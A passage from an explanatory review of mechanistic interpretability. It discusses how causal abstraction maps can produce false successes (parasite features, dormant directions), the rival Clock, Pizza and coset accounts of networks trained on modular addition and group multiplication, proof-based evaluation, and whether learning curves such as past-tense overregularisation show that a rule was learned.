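
The network contributes only a threshold. Whoever wrote the table worked out the parities, compared them with the numbers and chose activations to suit.

### The theorem and the untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that maps of this kind exist very widely. Take any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
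2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map. This holds for swaps that use activations from real inputs or from earlier swaps, the kind researchers normally perform.

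The example shows how the map uses each condition. Because different inputs have different activations, the map can recover the input from a layer and assign any variable the value that the algorithm gives it. When a swap creates a combination that no input produces, such as "1, even", the map can use an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, provided one exists. Because the inputs form a list, the map can handle these combinations one at a time.

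These conditions are easy to meet. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly give different inputs different activations, if we ignore numerical rounding. In theory, some language models can't produce every output, but this seems to be rare in practice.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also trained three kinds of map. These used individual units, linear transformations like the rotations in distributed alignment search, and reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. On the equality task, the linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, a similar drop to the one in the original experiment. With the non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network combines the two comparisons.

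The account based only on the first object's identity stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their non-linear maps weren't flexible enough to capture it, because the activations seem to contain the object's identity.

They also tested language models on sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a pear to", which should continue with *Ann*. Their rule account has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the same order the second time. The models, from the Pythia family, had 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and only the two largest learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't pick out the right name, so the map must have supplied that ability.

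The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before the model had learned anything useful. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

### Parasite features

Linear maps are too limited for the theorem to apply, but they can also produce false successes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) open *Parasite Features* with a thought experiment. They take a language model that correctly chooses between *is* and *are* and add a unit that registers the subject's gender. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. They then consider an absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones.

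Suppose the gender unit is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Another unit encodes grammatical number. It is −0.5 for both phrases, and the model chooses a plural verb if it is above 0. As pairs of gender and number activations, "the man" is (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is (1, −0.5). A researcher swaps activity along the diagonal between the two axes, with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source. The phrases differ only in gender, by 2, but the swap splits this difference equally and raises both units by 1. The new state is (0, 0.5), so the model chooses a plural verb, as the absurd rule predicts.

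The swap reads a signal from a direction that separates the inputs by gender and writes it along another direction that controls the verb. Nothing in the model normally connects the two directions. The researchers call the resulting variable a parasite feature and the route from gender to the verb a spurious pathway.

A rotation can exploit such a pathway only to a limited extent. It has to read and write along the same direction, so if the two directions are at right angles, it can pass on at most half of the difference that it reads. General linear maps have no such limit. If **h***ᵦ* and **h***ₛ* are the activations on the base and source inputs, swapping one variable gives

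**h**\* = **h***ᵦ* + (**r** · (**h***ₛ* − **h***ᵦ*)) **w**

where **r** is the direction the map reads from and **w** the one it writes to. For a rotation, **r** and **w** are the same. For other linear maps, the only requirement is that **r** · **w** = 1. If **d** is the direction that separates the inputs and **s** the one that steers the output, at right angles to **d**, the map can use **r** = **d** and **w** = **d** + λ**s**. It then multiplies the difference it reads by λ, which can be as large as the researcher or the search likes.

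The multiplier λ has to be large enough to change the output when the two inputs belong to different groups, but small enough to leave it unchanged when they belong to the same group. Suppose that inputs from different groups differ by at least 2 along **d**, and inputs from the same group by at most 0.1. Suppose also that a shift of more than 3 along **s**, in the right direction, always changes the output and a shift of less than 0.5 never does. Then any λ between 1.5 and 5 works. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires only tight, well-separated groups and a direction that steers the output. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

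One search for parasite features used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then applies a general linear function to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. This parasite is harmless because the model normally follows "the woman" with a singular verb, and anyone who looked at its outputs would reject the rule.

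The other main experiment tested a more plausible rule. When adding 27 and 64, a person sums the ones digits to 11, carries 1 to the tens and gets 91. If a model works this way, swapping in the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, but an earlier benchmark study couldn't locate the carry with rotations. The more flexible maps appeared to find it. But the same kind of map could also make the supposed carry change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy for each. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when the ones digits carry, so success with 10, the amount a real carry adds, is poor evidence that the model uses this signal to carry.

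Removing activity from the two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The model's accuracy therefore barely depends on the supposed carry variable, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. These results do not show that the model has no carry variable, since it could store one in a form the search missed.

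Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasite features in all four tasks they report, and the gender parasite in other models too. They think such features are probably common. But they designed three of the tasks to contain a nonsensical connection, so the results don't measure how often a search for a sensible variable finds a parasite feature instead.

### The dispute about dormant directions

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024 that also combines two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other, called dormant, doesn't distinguish the inputs in normal operation, but activity along it would change the output. Swapping activity along a mixture of the two can activate the dormant direction and make it look as though the network was already using the variable. Makelov and colleagues considered such a result unfaithful because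 it relies on activity that has no effect on the rest of the network.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that later layers don't use. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.) Suppose a network stores a variable by raising two units together, and later layers read only the second. The natural place to look for the variable is the diagonal between the two units. A swap along that diagonal changes both units, and the change to the first has no effect, even though the network does use the variable.

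In the genuine case, the unit that later layers read rises and falls with the variable on ordinary inputs with no swaps, whereas activity along a dormant direction does not. Recording activity along the direction that affects the output would therefore help to tell the two cases apart. The same check would expose the gender parasite, because the number unit is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". The check could fail on a badly chosen set of sentences, for instance if most of the feminine subjects were plural.

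Parasite features are a broader problem than Makelov's illusion. The direction that separates the inputs may have a real use elsewhere in the model, and the steering direction may be active on many ordinary inputs. A swap can then produce a state that looks normal, even though the model would not reach it from those inputs.

### Several accounts of one network

Several rule-based descriptions can also fit the same network without any of them being an illusion. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), finds that a circuit can fit more than one algorithm and that several circuits can fit the same algorithm.

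Even a tiny network can fit many rule-based descriptions. One such network outputs 1 only when its two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. Each of its three hidden units turns on in exactly that case, and the output unit turns on if any of them does. Any one, two or all three of the hidden units are enough for the task, so there are seven possible circuits. An investigator could describe what each hidden unit computes as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "the first is on and the second off, or the reverse". Just these two descriptions give 14 combinations of circuit and algorithm, all of which predict the outputs perfectly.

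Different rule-based descriptions of a network can be compatible, just as a program and a circuit diagram can both describe one computer. They conflict only if they attribute different contributions to the same part of the network.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define a faithful interpretation in a way that allows for error. Let K be a circuit, S the set of inputs in the task, and A an algorithm. A is an η-faithful interpretation of K if A is a causal abstraction of K and

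distance(A(*x*), K(*x*)) ≤ η for every *x* in S

The number η bounds only the error in the outputs. Whether the algorithm's steps are right depends on the causal abstraction requirement, and therefore on which alignment maps the researcher allows. Every circuit is also a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, with η = 0, but this interpretation explains nothing.

Sun and Toneva respond to non-uniqueness by testing whether two networks share an interpretation, without first specifying it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both. They alter parts of each network that don't matter for the task to produce variants that should have the same interpretation. They then compare each network's hidden activations with those of its own variant and the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be no closer to its own variant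 than to the other network, on average. The score is 1 in that case and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

They tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They designed six procedures by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. On the task with *Ann* and *Ben*, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families.

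So the method can still distinguish some networks despite non-uniqueness, but it assumes that a linear comparison of activations captures the differences that matter. Sun and Toneva note that if one allows every alignment map, the set of networks that implement an algorithm becomes so large that it is almost uninformative.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard take the most permissive position. They allow a researcher to redescribe a network's activity in new variables, using a reversible translation, and then group these variables into those of an algorithm. If the result is a causal abstraction, they count the network as implementing the algorithm. Their definition depends on which class of translations is allowed, but they are inclined to accept any class, even an unrestricted one, because they argue that a researcher can always use a successful map to control the network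 and produce any result that the algorithm predicts.

They recognise that the consequences can be odd. A circuit for the equality task might have one part that checks whether the first pair matches and another that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair, but one can infer whether it matches from the outputs of these two parts, because it matches exactly when they agree. A translation can therefore turn this circuit into the procedure that checks both pairs and compares the results. But to set the first result to "no match", a researcher has to rewire the part that computes the answer so that it reports whether the second pair differs, which adds a check that the original circuit lacked.

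Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as implementation but doubt that it explains much. They think a good explanation should also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Their distinction between implementation and explanation is useful, but it makes implementation too weak a test to separate faithful rule accounts from heuristic ones, since the perverse parity rule also counts as implemented. They are somewhat reassured that Sutter, Minder and colleagues found the strange maps hard to learn. The maps were hard to learn for the account based on the first object's identity, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues got perfect scores on the untrained language models without much trouble.

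Their emphasis on new inputs suggests requiring a map to work on kinds of input that weren't used to fit it, which would rule out maps that memorise. In the parity example, the map assigns "1, even" to an activation of 5, so it will be wrong when the network is given the number 5, which produces the same activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found a similar failure in their language models, where accuracy was low on sentences with names that hadn't appeared when they fitted the map. But a rule account that is true of how a network handles familiar names could also fail this requirement, if the network uses different parts to handle unfamiliar ones.

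Parasite features can pass this test. In one of their extra tasks, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that described an entertainment or a meal with two adjectives, and fitted a map that made the topic control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. They fitted the map on nouns such as *movie* and *dinner*, then tested it on new adjectives and new nouns, such as *concert* and *breakfast*. When the topic changed, the swaps still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The model distinguishes entertainment from food even for new words, so a map that misuses this distinction will generalise.

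Another option is to prefer simple maps. Researchers working on probes faced the same choice and proposed measures such as how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels or how much information it takes to describe the probe. A penalty for complexity would exclude long tables like the parity map. But it assumes that the network itself uses its variables in simple ways, and someone still has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide this, which is the dilemma in their title. Still, their results give some reason to care about simplicity. As the largest Pythia model learned its task, progressively simpler maps became sufficient, while the most complex map scored almost the same throughout.

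Most researchers take a simple map to mean a linear one. This excludes the parity map, because no linear function of 1, 2, 3 and 4 separates the odd numbers from the even ones. Requiring linearity assumes that networks store each variable along straight directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, but some smaller networks do use non-linear codes. Recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so a single line holds the same symbol at several positions. Researchers who search only linear maps could reject a correct rule-based description of such a network and still accept a parasite.

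The strictest restriction is locality, which gives each variable its own units and allows no mixing. It would exclude the diagonal swap between gender and number. But it assumes that individual units have separate meanings, which is plausible for the sparse networks that Gao and colleagues trained but much less plausible for ordinary ones. In an ordinary network, failing to find the variables under this restriction is weak evidence that they are absent, since a rotation may still find them, as it did in the equality network.

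All the false successes described here depend on choosing the map to suit the rule account's predictions, and fixing the map in advance prevents this. A researcher could derive the map from the weights by tracing which activity later layers use. In the gender example, this would exclude the gender unit because it has no outgoing connections. The method assumes that the researcher can locate a variable before testing it, and a small mistake can make a true account fail, as in the network with the 20-degree rotation. A less demanding option is to fit the map on one task and test it unchanged on another. That works only if the network uses the same variable in both tasks, and a parasite could still pass if its steering direction has the same effect in each.

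## Rival rule accounts of a network trained on modular addition

Modular addition, a very small task, has raised several of these problems in practice. In January 2023, researchers published a detailed account of how a transformer adds numbers modulo a prime. Within months, another group showed that similar networks can use a different method. The networks in both studies get nearly every possible sum right, so comparing their answers can't show which method a network uses.

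### Adding on a circle

Adding two whole numbers modulo *p* means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by *p*. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. If *p* = 7, then 5 + 4 gives 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers and scores each of the 113 possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these, then learned to get almost all the other pairs right.

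According to Nanda and colleagues, the network works in three steps. It first turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number. It then combines the two points using the identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

These give the point at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). The circle takes care of the remainder, because adding *p* to a number only adds *k* full turns. Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* using

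cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos *wc* + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin *wc*

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of two quantities from the previous step, so the output weights can compute it. The score is 1 if *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise.

When *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn past 102.9, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1. Answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, answers 0 and 4 score −0.22, and answers 5 and 6 score −0.90.

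With *p* = 113, a single circle would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the closest wrong answers, which would score 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the first circle, but if all five circles counted equally, its total would be only 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer.

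### Evidence from weights and ablation

Nanda and colleagues looked for these circles in the weights using a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The table that turns each number into a vector contained only six frequencies of any strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five.

If the account is right, the output weights should depend on ten directions in the hidden neurons' activity, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each of the five frequencies. Ten such directions reproduced the output weights with an error of less than 0.55 per cent. The predicted cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the activity along each direction. A weighted sum of the five cosines in the last step explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores.

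The researchers then altered the network and measured its loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised it much more, while keeping only those five cut it by 70 per cent.

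So the simplified network does the task better than the original. This is good evidence that the leftover activity doesn't help, but it also means the account is inexact, because it leaves out noise that makes the real network slightly worse.

Most of this evidence concerns the frequencies the network uses and what its neurons contain after combining the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues also found two attention heads that approximately compute products of sines and cosines. But a network that combined the points without multiplying anything would be just as likely to arrange numbers in circles, use few frequencies and perform worse when those frequencies were removed.

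### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such a network. They gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. They then trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One kind was standard. In the other, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, which removed the part of the network best suited to multiplying.

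The second network also places numbers on circles, but it then takes the average of the two points. The midpoint's first coordinate is

½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

and the second is the same with sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) at the end. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. To find the sum, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, so Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza.

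A midpoint gives only half the angle that the output needs. The network can double it using absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The two methods give these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

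The table shows what this means for four sums that equal 2 modulo 7, again with *k* = 1.

| Sum | Clock, score for 2 | Clock, score for 1 or 3 | Pizza, score for 2 | Pizza, score for 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both methods give the right answer every time, since the extra factor in the Pizza shrinks all the scores for a pair equally. In the Clock, all four sums lead to the same combined point, but the Pizza's midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. An interchange intervention could therefore distinguish the methods. If a researcher replaced the combined point for 6 + 3 with the one for 1 + 1, the score for 2 would stay the same in a Clock but rise from 0.22 to 1.00 in a Pizza.

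The Pizza fails completely when two numbers are exactly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. This can't happen when *p* is odd, but nearly opposite numbers still get weak scores, so noise can lead to a wrong answer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the Pizza account predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the standard network.

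On each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores of the network with fixed attention. The Clock formula explained about 75 per cent, even though it describes the wrong method. If nobody had thought of the Pizza formula, researchers might have accepted the Clock formula as a fairly good approximation.

### Sorting networks between the two

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the methods into two measures. Gradient symmetry compares a score's response to a small change in the first number's vector with its response to the same change in the second's. The two responses are the same in a Pizza, which averages the vectors, but generally differ in a Clock, which multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's scores among pairs with the same *a* − *b*,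 divided by their spread among all pairs. It should be low in a Pizza.

The network with fixed attention had a gradient symmetry of 99.37 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33.36 per cent and 0.85 for the standard network. The researchers then trained networks with intermediate amounts of adjustable attention. The Pizza was more common at low amounts and the Clock at higher amounts, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, this change occurred at a higher amount of adjustable attention. Some networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

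However, many networks used neither method in its pure form. Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and no more than 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met the researchers' strict standard for arranging numbers in circles. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study. They defined the Pizza by the way its scores depend on *a* − *b*, and found that real networks produce this pattern with more complicated circuits than their simple example, so the label "Pizza" covers a family of circuits.

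### Multiplying matrices or counting positions

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and can always be undone. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

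*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve all such tasks with a generalised version of the Clock. The network turns each element *a* into a matrix ρ(*a*), chosen so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). It multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, then scores each answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*. The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

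They tested this on a network with one hidden layer that had learned S₅. Traces of just two kinds of matrix, 1 by 1 and 4 by 4, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its scores. They could recover both matrices for *ab* almost perfectly from the hidden neurons. Removing the activity corresponding to the 4 by 4 matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with the same design and training but concluded instead that the neurons sort rearrangements into cosets, which are classes such as "all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5". A neuron could check whether two rearrangements combine to do this. If the first moves object 1 to place *m*, and the second moves whatever is in place *n* to place 5, then object 1 ends up in place 5 only if *m* = *n*. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0,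 −2 or −4 depending on *m*, and the opposite value depending on *n*, so its total input is 0 exactly when the two places match. With 25 such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, the network can identify the whole combined rearrangement.

A network using this method would produce much of the evidence for matrix multiplication without multiplying any matrices. The trace of the 4-by-4 matrix for a rearrangement is the number of objects that stay where they are, minus 1. The trace for *abc*⁻¹ is therefore the number of objects that *ab* and *c* move to the same place, minus 1. A network that counts these objects will have scores that fit the trace formula. The matrix for *ab* is also easy to recover, because the answers to the 25 checks are the entries of a 5-by-5 matrix that contains the same information as the 4-by-4 matrix.

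Stander and colleagues concluded that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Apart from the single-entry matrices, they found no sign that the network multiplies matrices. They also tested predictions specific to cosets. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 when its total input is negative, so it misses about half the mismatches between *m* and *n*, all of which an absolute value would detect. When they replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, the networks stayed accurate and their loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

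Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, thought neither account was complete. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not fit the coset account, and got results in the same direction. Passing these interventions was therefore only weak support for the coset account, although failing them could have shown an account to be false.

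Wu and colleagues found a structure that both groups had missed. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, much as turning a tetrahedron can swap its corners. For the 4-by-4 matrices of S₅, the smallest such set has five vectors, and each neuron handles one pair of them, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. This structure explains both earlier findings. A neuron's inputs come from the entries of one kind of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The inputs are constant on cosets because they depend only on where the matrix sends a particular vector.

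The new account also explains why networks learned S₅'s second kind of 4-by-4 matrix less often than the first, which Chughtai and colleagues couldn't explain. The second kind's smallest set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit for it needs at least 100 neurons.

### A common scheme for modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are also versions of one method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share each remainder form a coset, and 10 is where the two cosets overlap.

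Even when the modulus is prime, a neuron can group numbers in roughly the way that remainders do. With a modulus of 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, its response falls off gradually around a circle, so it picks out a class of numbers without a sharp boundary. The correct answer belongs to one such class at each frequency, and adding the contributions from several frequencies gives it a clearly higher total than any other answer.

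This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention, for both prime and composite moduli, and the counts fitted logarithmic curves closely. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception because they learn every possible frequency.

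The result from McCracken and colleagues counts against the view that the Clock and the Pizza have nothing important in common, but it doesn't refute either account. They deliberately ignore how a network's weights produce its activations, and they accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can carry out their scheme. A Pizza's scores still depend on *a* − *b*, unlike a Clock's.

Some of their evidence doesn't distinguish between the two methods. In one comparison, they keep *b* at 5, vary *a*, and show that neurons from the different networks respond in similar waves once the numbers are put in a suitable order. Both accounts predict this similarity, because with *b* fixed, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) is a wave in *a*, and cos *wa* + cos *wb* is the same kind of wave plus a constant.

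Multiplication modulo *p* also seemed at first to require a different, less readable method, because networks trained on it use nearly all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of Fourier transform. If *p* is prime, every number from 1 to *p* − 1 is a power of some fixed number modulo *p*, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. With a transform suited to these exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding on circles.

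*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the trigonometric account also fits an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures, at least in the simplest case, where each number always has the same picture.

### Turning an account into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a more demanding test of rule accounts in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an account to write a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but it takes a long time and requires no understanding of the network. A good account should make it possible to prove a high minimum with much less computation. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the account leaves unexplained.

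They tried this on 151 small transformers that had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In these networks, an attention head gives a number about 3.4 times more weight for each increase of 1 in its value, and copies the numbers it attends to. Testing all 16.8 million possible inputs took around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. A proof that used part of the account guaranteed 95.3 per cent with about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer. A proof that relied on more of the account needed about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed 70.2 per cent.

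The guarantee weakens because the weights also contain small irregularities that look like noise. In practice, these mostly do little harm, but someone who can't explain them has to allow for all of them pushing the score in the wrong direction. This allowance grows as errors pass through the network.

Wu and colleagues used the method to compare the rival accounts of S₅. Their program builds an idealised network that follows an account exactly and measures the right answer's lead in that network's scores. It then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 7, the real network must also be right. Under Wu and colleagues' account, the lead is the same for every input, so the program has to run the idealised network only once.

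They trained 100 networks on S₅. Checking a network's accuracy by trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and their own proof took 0.75 seconds. That proof guaranteed close to 100 per cent accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest, so the average guarantee was 50.4 per cent. The coset account guaranteed 0 per cent for every network.

A failed proof doesn't refute an account, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset program may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. A successful proof can't distinguish between two accounts that describe the same idealised weights in different words, because both yield the same guarantee. Still, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) favours the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together, whereas interventions don't measure how much an account simplifies the network.

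By examining the failures, Wu and colleagues also found differences between networks that earlier tests had missed. In 45 of the 100 networks, either the neurons didn't share a direction that they should share under the account, or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs replace an exact sum with an approximation. They report that Yip and colleagues had found something similar in modular addition, where ReLU neurons approximate an integral by adding up many small contributions. Yet all the networks Wu and colleagues examined, including those they couldn't explain, had the properties described by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues.

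## Stages of learning as evidence for rules

The rival accounts of modular addition and S₅ describe trained networks. Pinker and Prince's third test concerns how a network learned, and whether it acquired the components of a rule system one after another.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

Psychologists who study children have often looked for a sudden change in behaviour as a sign that a rule has been learned. But a network's behaviour can change suddenly even when its connections change gradually. Suppose a unit produces *-ed* when its total input exceeds 0.5, and each round of training raises that input by 0.01 for every verb, starting from zero. The network adds no endings for the first 50 rounds, then adds *-ed* to every verb in round 51.

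Scoring can have a similar effect. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each step succeeds half the time, the network gets about 0.1 per cent of its answers right. At 90 per cent per step it gets 35 per cent right, and at 99 per cent it gets 90 per cent right. More than half of the improvement comes after each step is 90 per cent reliable.

A sudden change in a network's outputs is neither sufficient nor necessary for it to have learned a new rule. The mechanism for the rule may compete with memorised answers and gradually determine more of the outputs during training. Or the mechanism may be complete before it has any visible effect, because the network has already memorised the right answer to every training example.

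### Overregularisation in children and networks

Children learning English often say *broke* and *brought* correctly at first. Later they also make errors such as *breaked* and *bringed*, sometimes on verbs they used to get right, and they add *-ed* to invented verbs. The correct and incorrect forms coexist for a long time before the errors disappear. Psychologists call these errors overregularisation, and the fall and recovery in accuracy a U-shaped curve. The traditional explanation is that children first memorise forms, then acquire the rule and apply it too widely, and finally learn that a stored exception blocks it. On this view, the first errors like *bringed* show that the child has acquired a new component, the rule.

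Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network went through a similar sequence without any separate component for the rule, so the sequence alone is poor evidence for a rule. The network first learned a few irregular verbs. Training on many regular verbs then strengthened the connections to *-ed* until they outweighed the connections for forms such as *brought*. Further practice on the irregular verbs restored their correct forms.

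Pinker and Prince objected that the training set had produced the network's second stage. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20 to 80 per cent when training moved from the first ten verbs to the full 420, and the network's errors on irregular verbs began at exactly that point. They argued that other changes in the mix of verbs could make the network produce almost any learning curve, including one that started with overregularisation and then moved to correct irregular forms.

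Rumelhart and McClelland had suggested that children's vocabularies change in a similar way, because the most common verbs are mostly irregular and children learn the rarer, regular ones later. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. About half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no consistent increase before the errors began. Irregular verbs also occurred three times as often as regular ones in 49 hours of adults' speech to a girl called Eve, who was overregularising at the time. Plurals are another problem for the explanation. Only four of the 25 most common English nouns for countable, concrete things are irregular, and children never go through a period when most of the plurals they know are irregular. Yet a boy called Adam said *feet* nine times in the recorded samples before he first said *foots*.

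The objection follows the general principle in *Stagewise Cognitive Development* that a jump in behaviour counts as a real change of stage only if its causes vary smoothly (Van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992). If the causes also jump, they are enough to explain the jump in behaviour.

This is a serious problem for Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation of children's timing, but it doesn't show that children acquire a rule. Pinker and Prince considered several other causes. A mechanism for rules might mature late, or start working only when a child knows enough regular verbs. They thought the most likely explanation was that young children haven't yet recognised *bring* and *brought* as forms of the same verb, so they have no pairs to learn from. But a lack of pairs would delay a network as much as a rule-learner. If this explanation is right, we can't infer from the first stage which kind of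 learner the child is.

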